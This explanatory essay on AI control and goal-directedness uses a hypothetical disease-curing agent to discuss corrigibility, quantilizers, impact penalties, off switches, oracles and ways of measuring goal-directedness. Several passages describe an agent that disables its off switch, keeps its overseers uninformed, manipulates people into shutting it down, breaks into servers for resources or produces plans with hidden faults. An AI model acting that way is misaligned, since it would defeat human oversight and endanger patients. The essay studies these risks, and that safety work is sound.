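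### Why would an uncertain machine ask?

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat "cure the disease" as evidence about what people want, and would expect them to want many other things as well.

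Quanta Magazine uses an example to explain why such a machine would let people overrule it. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. He estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. He can also ask Harriet, who will either let him go ahead or switch him off.

If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that Harriet wants the room, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she switches Robbie off, and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, which is 8 more than booking the room straight away. This gain of 8 is the value of information again, except that Robbie is learning about the goal instead of the world.

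A machine looking for a cure in this way might identify forced experiments as an option, but it would be uncertain how much people care about speed compared with consent. A wrong guess could have terrible results, and asking would take only a few minutes. Russell told Pomeroy that people ask in this way all the time. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee and finds that it costs 13 euros may come back to check that the other person still wants it.

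Asking is worth less if people give bad answers. Suppose Harriet has a fixed chance of making a mistake, either stopping Robbie when she wants the room or letting him go ahead when she doesn't. He should still ask if that chance is below about 31%. But if he has watched her for years and narrowed the range to between −1 and +21, he should ask only if that chance is below about 0.2%, even though the average is still 10.

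The more certain the machine is about people's preferences, the less reason it has to accept correction. If it became confident and was wrong, it would ignore people's corrections when they were most needed.

The machine must also be able to learn something by asking. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that an uncertain machine that can get no more evidence about the objective acts just like one whose fixed goal is the average of the possibilities, so Robbie would book the room.

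People's behaviour can also be misleading evidence of what they want. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed people always act rationally might conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Preferences change over time too, and a machine could try to make them easier to satisfy, perhaps by persuading patients with D that they didn't mind dying. Patients with D and patients with E would disagree about who should get the next laboratory, and Russell lists how to combine such conflicting preferences among the problems still to solve.

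### Choosing among ordinary plans

Another approach keeps the same goal but makes the agent search less hard for the best plan. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* proposes an agent that starts with ordinary plans, such as those human research teams might suggest. It ranks them by how well it expects them to work, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random. With q = 0.001, it picks from the best thousandth.

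A satisficer, which takes the first plan that is good enough, might think of a terrible plan first. A quantilizer can also pick a terrible plan, but we can limit the chance. Suppose 1,000 out of a billion ordinary plans would lead to a catastrophe, so that a plan chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the best thousandth is choosing among a million plans. Even if all 1,000 catastrophic plans have enough predicted cures to be in that group, the quantilizer has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking one. An agent that always chose the plan with the most predicted cures could be certain to pick one.

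A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary plans. The agent discards all but a fraction q of the plans and chooses evenly among the rest, so no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. This has a great advantage over a list of forbidden actions, because nobody has to say in advance what the harm might be.

The guarantee becomes weaker as the task becomes harder. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would cure D, and the agent can tell which ones. With q = 0.001, a tenth of the plans it chooses from would work, so it has a 10% chance of success. With q = 0.0001, it is sure to succeed, but the limit on the risk of catastrophe rises to 1%. If only one plan in ten million would cure D, the agent would need a q of one in ten million to be sure of success, and the limit would exceed 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nobody has cured D by ordinary means, so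 plans that work may be very rare.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If the agent makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. It could avoid this by choosing one policy for the whole project, but it would then need ordinary ten-year policies to choose from. The ordinary plans also have to be safe. If one research team in a hundred would hide a dangerous side effect, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might hide one every time.

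### How would a machine count side effects?

The agent could also lose points for changing things it wasn't asked to change. This requires a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a way to measure how far each plan departs from it. The simplest way is to list features of the world and count how many would differ from the baseline.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proposes a method that doesn't need such a list. The agent considers a range of other goals it might have had and works out how much an action would change its ability to achieve each one. Smashing a vase would make any goal involving the vase harder to achieve, and taking over twenty laboratories would make many goals easier. The method penalizes both kinds of change, so it discourages gaining power as well as breaking things. Russell expects a machine that is uncertain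 about people's preferences to be similarly cautious without a separate penalty, since it would avoid changing things whose value it didn't know.

Penalising the D agent for its effects causes trouble because a cure is itself a very large effect. Suppose an ordinary programme would cure 55,000 people who would otherwise die, while a programme of forced trials would cure 60,000 but kill 5,000 healthy people. The agent scores one point for each cure and loses w points for each person who lives or dies as a result of the plan. The best score in each row is in bold.

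| Penalty per person (w) | Ordinary programme | Forced trials | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,000 | **60,000** | 0 |
| 0.4 | 33,000 | **34,000** | 0 |
| 0.6 | **22,000** | 21,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | **5,500** | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −5,500 | −11,500 | **0** |

The agent makes the right choice only if the penalty is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, it runs the forced trials, and above it, it lets everyone die. If the forced trials would kill only 50 people, the penalty has to be between 0.99 and 1. Somebody would have to set it that precisely without knowing which plans the agent will think of.

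We could tell the agent not to count the patients' survival as a side effect, but the 55,000 survivors will also work, vote and have children, none of which would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If these effects count, the agent has a reason to keep the survivors from affecting anybody else. It might even cure them by year ten, as its goal requires, and then let them die so that the world returns to its baseline. If the effects of the cure don't count, the agent needs to know which effects those are. The survivors' children seem clearly to be among them, but a hospital that closes because the agent hired its nurses for a trial is a less clear case.

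A penalty is much easier to use when the task itself requires very little change to the world. A machine that designs a molecule and prints the formula could have a strict limit on everything else it does, and people could decide what to do with the formula.

### Will the machine let people stop it?

If nobody can state the goal perfectly, people will want to be able to switch the machine off when they see it going wrong. This would be easy if they already knew how to cure D. Suppose the cure takes 10,000 steps and somebody has written them all down. A programmer could build a machine that checks the off switch before each step, stops if anyone has pressed it, and otherwise carries out the step. Interfering with the switch isn't on the list, so the machine never does it, and it makes no predictions that could give it a reason to.

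Nobody has such a list for D, so the machine has to search for the steps. It keeps the steps that it predicts will lead to more cures, and disabling the off switch could be one of them, since the machine can't cure anyone while it is off. The programmer can still include the check before each step, but the same search that finds a way around a biological obstacle can find a way around the check, perhaps by keeping the person at the switch from learning anything worrying.

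We could try to give the machine a reason to stop when asked. Suppose it expects to cure 55,000 people if it keeps running, and we give it a bonus if someone switches it off. If the bonus is worth less than 55,000 cures, the machine still has a reason to protect itself, and if it is worth more, the machine has a reason to get itself switched off, for example by frightening people. If the two are exactly equal, it has no reason to do either, but the bonus has to change whenever the forecast does. The machine also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might let the switch break if repairing it took any time or resources.

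More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent would compare plans separately for each time it might stop, such as year five or year nine, and would never compare one stopping time with another. Suppose disabling the off switch would use up money that could have cured 100 people. If the agent runs until year nine, disabling the switch means 100 fewer cures, and if it stops in year five, it has gained nothing. Disabling the switch makes the agent more likely to reach year nine, but that doesn't count in favour of the plan, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

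Thornley and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could press a button to delay its own shutdown. An agent got less reward if it kept choosing the same length of run, so it had to vary the length while still collecting as many coins as it could in the time available. The agents learned to do both, which shows that training can produce the pattern in a very simple setting. Collecting a few coins on a grid takes almost no planning, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern would survive in a machine that could run a research programme. An agent like this also wouldn't use any resources to prevent a power cut from ending its work, so people would have to protect the project.

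An off switch is useful only if people see a reason to press it in time. They would notice quickly if the D agent sedated 100,000 patients, but if its treatment killed people in year eleven, they might not find out until everyone had taken it.

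## Does finding a cure require a machine that pursues goals?

Constraints, penalties and off switches are ways to make a machine with a goal safer. People could avoid many of the problems these measures address by curing D with machines that have no goal of their own. Barnett and Gillen doubt this is possible, because they think any machine able to cure a disease like cancer would have to act as if it were pursuing an outcome.

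### Barnett and Gillen's argument

Their 2024 report concerns machines that could replace human researchers on a very large project, or speed them up about thirtyfold. They compare curing cancer to the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list the actions that would cure cancer, so people can specify the task only by its result. Someone who follows a cake recipe has an easier task, because the recipe lists the actions.
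2. The obstacles are new and varied. A researcher may lack a skill, run out of money, or have to decide which of several conflicting results to believe.
3. There are too many possible obstacles for anyone to store an answer to each one beforehand.
4. The machine therefore has to work out its answers as the obstacles arise. Successful answers may have nothing in common except that they lead to the result, so the machine needs a way to recognise actions that do.
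5. If a machine can do this reliably, we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it chooses actions to bring about the result.

If a machine has already overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a result, we should expect it to overcome another similar one.

By their test, success at an outcome goal depends almost entirely on how things turn out. They count a rule as a constraint if, once we know what the machine did early on, the final outcome adds almost nothing to what we know about whether it obeyed. For example, we can tell whether the D agent gave someone a drug without consent even if we don't know how many patients survived. Many tasks combine the two, as in chess, where the rules limit the moves and checkmate is the outcome.

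Barnett and Gillen claim only that the machine would pursue outcomes approximately, well enough to do the task. A walking robot, for example, may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall. They also accept that some useful machines, such as ones that write fairly simple code, can be safe because their tasks lack these features.

The third step depends on how often the same obstacles come up. Suppose the D programme could meet any of 10,000 obstacles but will actually meet 50, and a machine takes an hour to work out each answer. Preparing for every obstacle would take 10,000 hours, while working out answers only as obstacles arise would take 50. But if 1,000 similar programmes each met 50 obstacles from the same list, working out every answer afresh would take 50,000 hours. Preparing all the answers once and sharing them would still take only 10,000.

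Stored answers work well for familiar problems, which may be why heart specialists could reason straight from a murmur to a leaking valve. They don't help with problems that have no stored answer, and the search for a first cure will probably involve some of these. Barnett and Gillen add that the machine would need facts and skills that didn't exist when people trained it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate.

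### Can people ask only for a plan?

People could instead build an *oracle*, a machine that only answers questions. They would ask it how to cure D, read its plan, and decide whether to carry it out.

The oracle's plan may itself be dangerous. If every possible plan for curing D were ranked by how likely it is to work, most would fail, and many of those near the top would involve gathering a lot of resources, because resources help with almost any obstacle. Since nobody can write down a response to every possible experimental result, some plans would also involve building a machine that pursues a cure and letting it decide what to do. A plan that protects everything people care about has to meet many more conditions than one that merely works, so harmful plans might greatly outnumber harmless ones. An oracle that searched only for the plan most likely to work could then recommend a harmful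 one without having any goals of its own.

This claim is about a list nobody has seen, so we don't know what share of the plans would be harmful. But it shows that taking away a machine's ability to act doesn't make its advice safe.

People could read the plans and reject the bad ones. If only one plan in 100 million is both effective and safe, and each takes ten hours to check, reading them at random would take more than 100,000 years. But people can also tell the oracle which plans are better. In the ideal case, where each judgement rules out half of the remaining plans, 27 judgements would be enough, or 270 hours of work. Researchers have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip in a similar way. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the robot learned from their choices.

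Telling whether a drug will kill people in year eleven is much harder than recognising a backflip, which anyone can do. An oracle that learned from people's choices would get better at producing plans that looked good to them, including plans with faults they couldn't see.

It might be safer to ask the machine for one experiment at a time. Suppose the D programme needs twenty experiments, and people spend a week checking each proposal. The checks would add twenty weeks. If the disease kills 5,000 patients a year, about 1,900 would die in that time. That is a serious loss, but the checks could still be justified if they prevented one disastrous trial. Checking every decision would be much less practical if the machine controlled a robotic laboratory and made thousands of decisions a day. People could also miss a harmful plan if each step looked harmless on its own, just as nobody could tell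 from the gene-switching experiment alone that it was part of a cure.

### Where would the danger begin?

Hardly anything in the argument about plans is specific to medicine, so we can test it by substituting other tasks. If we replace "cure D" with "beat a grandmaster at chess", the argument seems to imply that a strong chess program would be dangerous, yet computers have beaten grandmasters since the 1990s without trying to acquire anything. The argument doesn't seem to work for "write a great poem" either. It sounds much more convincing for "take over the galaxy". But the form of the argument is the same each time, so how convincing it is must depend on something about the task.

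Two likely candidates are how hard the task is and how much it involves the outside world:

| Task | What counts as success | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game | Checkmate | The opponent's moves |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers | A proof that others can check | Mathematical difficulties |
| Design a molecule that blocks a known protein | Blocking the protein in a laboratory test | Chemistry |
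| Found a billion-dollar company | A high enough market value | Customers, competitors, the law |
| Cure D | Patients alive and free of D | Biology, money, regulators, other people's plans |

A machine's design also affects which means it can choose. An ordinary chess program can choose only among legal moves, so it can't bribe its opponent. A machine that knew about the rest of the world and could act in it would have more ways to win.

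Curing D is hard and closely tied to the outside world, but we can't tell from this whether it is hard enough to be dangerous. The danger might begin with tasks half as difficult or ten times as difficult. The danger also depends on what the machine is best at. People learned to build civilisations long before they learned advanced mathematics, but a machine trained mainly on science might develop in the opposite order and be able to cure diseases while it was still bad at gaining power. That weakness would stop protecting people if the machine became capable enough in general to gain power easily, even if it was still better at other tasks. Whether a cure would come before then depends on how the particular machine develops, which we can't work out from the task.

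### Can people keep the goal and use machines as tools?

Somebody has to recognise which actions lead to a cure, and the best case for narrow tools starts from the fact that people can do this themselves. A research team could use one program to predict a protein's shape, another to rank compounds and a third to choose doses. People can define success for each program without mentioning what will happen to patients. A predicted shape, for example, is good if it matches the real one. The team as a whole would be pursuing a cure without any single program doing so.

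A program that suggests theories to explain laboratory data could work in the same way. It doesn't need to predict what people will do with its suggestions, which makes its task simpler. For the project as a whole, people can define a cure only by what happens to patients, but they don't have to give the program that definition. They can give it smaller problems as they come up, much as drug companies do with their specialists.

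The main disadvantage is that people might work too slowly. In the earlier example, curing D took four years of thinking and six years of experiments. If tools did 90% of the thinking instantly, people would need 0.4 years for the rest, and the project would take 6.4 years. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would finish in six years. At 5,000 deaths a year, the difference is 2,000 lives. If the tools did only half the thinking, the project would take eight years, and the difference would be 10,000 lives.

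The gap would be larger if an independent machine also chose better experiments. If it halved the experimental time to three years, it would save another 15,000 lives. That would give people a strong reason to build it, unless they could get equally good suggestions from an oracle or a tool and carry them out themselves.

Some designs fall between a tool and an independent agent. For example, a person could give a machine a new task each morning, and the machine could plan only until the evening. It would have much less reason to protect itself or gather resources for the years ahead, although a very capable machine could still do a lot of harm in a day.

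### Could a machine pursue goals only in its research?

Even if a machine must pursue outcomes to do research, it might not pursue them in every way it knows. Gillen and the AI researcher Matt MacDermott discuss this possibility in an unfinished online dialogue. Their example is a machine that can complete a six-month machine learning project. It sets objectives, tests ideas and revises its plans, but uses only the computers people have given it. It knows how to break into a server to use more processors, but it doesn't try.

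MacDermott distinguishes this from having a rule against break-ins. A machine with such a rule might think of the break-in and reject it, whereas his machine wouldn't think of it as an option. He thinks a machine can know many things without using all of them to pursue its goals. It might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Training could give it many habits that together produce good research without a general search through everything it knows.

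This is more plausible because language models can't always use the information they have when it would help. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Gillen replies that research constantly requires a machine to notice that it lacks something, look for it, and use it. After practising this in thousands of situations, the machine would probably do the same when it lacked processors. He claims that any truly new six-month project would contain more than ten parts that differ more from the machine's training than the search for processors does. MacDermott could not refute this. In the case of D, a machine that can work around a missing chemical can probably also look for a way around a missing laboratory.

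They also discuss training a model to prefer a certain style of research. MacDermott expects this to change which strategies the model considers, without changing its goal. Gillen agrees that training can produce such effects but doubts they would always last. After six months, the model might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, decide that this was holding it back, and practise having them. A preference that was part of its goal would be more likely to last.

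Gillen's reply is most convincing for limits that get in the way of the research. A machine that never learned to consider break-ins might discover them while looking for more processors. But developers can also train it to ask for processors when it runs out, in many different situations, so that asking becomes as general a habit as looking. As MacDermott acknowledges, though, they may not catch every harmful strategy during training.

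### Are existing models single-minded?

Amodei raises a related objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that many predictions of power-seeking AI assume that a model will pursue one narrow goal consistently, while research at Anthropic has found models to be psychologically much more complex. He cites work on models' introspection and on the personas they adopt. Amodei runs a company that sells such models, but he still thinks a more moderate version of the argument for power-seeking describes a real risk.

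One reply is that existing models can't yet cure a disease like D, and that a model able to do so would have to be more single-minded. This might be true, but it is hard to test if people treat every model that isn't single-minded as not yet capable enough.

Human behaviour supports both sides. People couldn't have reached the Moon without planning backward from the outcome. But experts often see the right move at once and do better than novices who try to work everything out from its consequences. People also often don't do things they know would help them. Similarly, a programming model might predict that controlling more computers would help it finish a program, but just write the code because that is what its training shaped it to do.

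Another reply is that someone could build a more powerful machine that would pursue its goal by every available means. That would be a reason to worry about what developers choose to build, but it wouldn't show that a cure requires such a machine.

### What have AI systems done in biomedical research?

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system built from several copies of its Gemini model. A scientist enters a research goal, and the copies propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested existing drugs that might be worth trying. Experts chose some of them to test, and several inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

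The co-scientist also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had already reached the same explanation through experiments but hadn't published it. But the system had access to a 2023 paper by the group that contained an important clue, so the match is less impressive than it first appears.

Robin, which the research organisation FutureHouse presented in May 2025, covered more of the research cycle. People asked it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear debris. It suggested an experiment and drugs to test. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next round. It identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The drug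 helped the cells clear debris in a dish, but this doesn't show that it helps patients.

A successor called Kosmos appeared in November 2025. A person gives it a dataset and an objective, and it can spend up to twelve hours reading papers and analysing the data. Independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, so the D agent couldn't safely base a trial on such a report without checking it.

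It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from the machine. In September 2026, Reuters reported in "Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system" that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in the discovery. The New York Times reported in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, we can learn little from the case about whether Claude could have chosen the problem and found the answer without the group.

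Whether we should call these systems agents depends on the definition, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no standard one. Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions, along with autonomy, learning and adaptation, interaction with an environment, and coherence over time. Robin proposed experiments to reach an outcome, so it showed some goal-directed behaviour. But it had less autonomy, because people chose the disease and carried out the experiments.

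Robin's second round of suggestions depended on the results of the first, as Barnett and Gillen would expect of a machine that works out its answers as it goes. But people kept control of the goal and the laboratory, which also fits the case for tools. A cell experiment involves few of the obstacles that would arise between a promising compound and 100,000 cured patients. We therefore can't tell from these systems whether a machine that handled the whole project would need a goal of its own.

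### How can researchers measure goal-directedness?

A high score on a task might show that a machine is trying hard or that it finds the task easy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They ask how much of its relevant ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

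Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices produce an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it reaches 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.7. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, which is higher than the score of a strong model that uses only some of its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing it separately on parts of the task. In one part, it had to estimate a block's height from measurements that were typically wrong by about 10%, and it could improve its estimate by measuring as often as it liked. The full tasks were to build a tall tower, to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to do the latter despite random errors and distracting text. The hardest version combined measuring, planning and building.

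They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, though both appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring.

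A model's score had little to do with how good it was at the task. GPT-4o was excellent at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed below its full ability.

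These results show that a model can have an ability without fully using it for the goal it has been given. But they don't refute Barnett and Gillen, since stacking five blocks doesn't require overcoming many new obstacles. The tested models are also now old, and the researchers couldn't reliably test models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses. The test also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

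In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a goal as something we may attribute to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, we consider predictions for every level of skill at getting cheese and use the one that fits best, which here also gives an 80% chance of going towards it. We then take the average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does, and subtract the same average for a coin toss:

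(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because knowing which option led to the cheese would let us predict its choice just as well.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell when they made the agent act randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted perfectly, because success in an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a goal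 of reaching just those squares predicted its path better.

They also proved that if an agent's actions can affect its goal only through certain intermediate conditions, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards those conditions as towards the goal. Suppose the D agent could affect patients only through what its laboratories had produced by year five. Observers could then look for evidence of its goal in year five instead of waiting to count the survivors in year ten.

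In practice, they would struggle to calculate the score, because the method requires trying different policies in the agent's environment and nobody can rerun the D programme for each one. The result also depends on what people choose to measure. An agent could score low on every outcome they considered because it was pursuing one they hadn't thought of.

### Is there an objective fact to measure?

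Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we can't completely remove such difficulties. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three equally well. Similarly, an agent that cured patients with D for nine years might want them to live, want its owners' approval, or want a high number in a database. Observers could learn more by changing the situation, as the experimenters did when they spoiled the rats' food, but they could always think of a slightly different goal that fitted the new results.

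Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. The D agent would face regulators, rival laboratories and patients, who might all respond to its plans.

Looking inside a machine may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same purpose. That is a good reason not to expect a single pattern that means "wants to cure D" in every machine. But the networks were very simple, and a method that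 fails on raw weights might still work on a network's activity while it performs a task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines that kind of internal activity alongside behaviour. In the behavioural tests, changes that left a task equally difficult had little effect on how the agent pursued its goal, and the agent coped with tasks that included instrumental goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence it. Similarly, an agent searching for a cure might work reliably in familiar laboratories but still be drawn towards something that only resembled its goal.

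Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model of an agent fits a system, not a goal that exists independently of the observer. They accept that such scores can still be useful, and recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents. People deciding whether to let a machine run the D programme would need to predict whether it would take over the drug factory when it ran short of laboratories. A simulation could help them if it was realistic enough, and they might not need to know the machine's one true goal.
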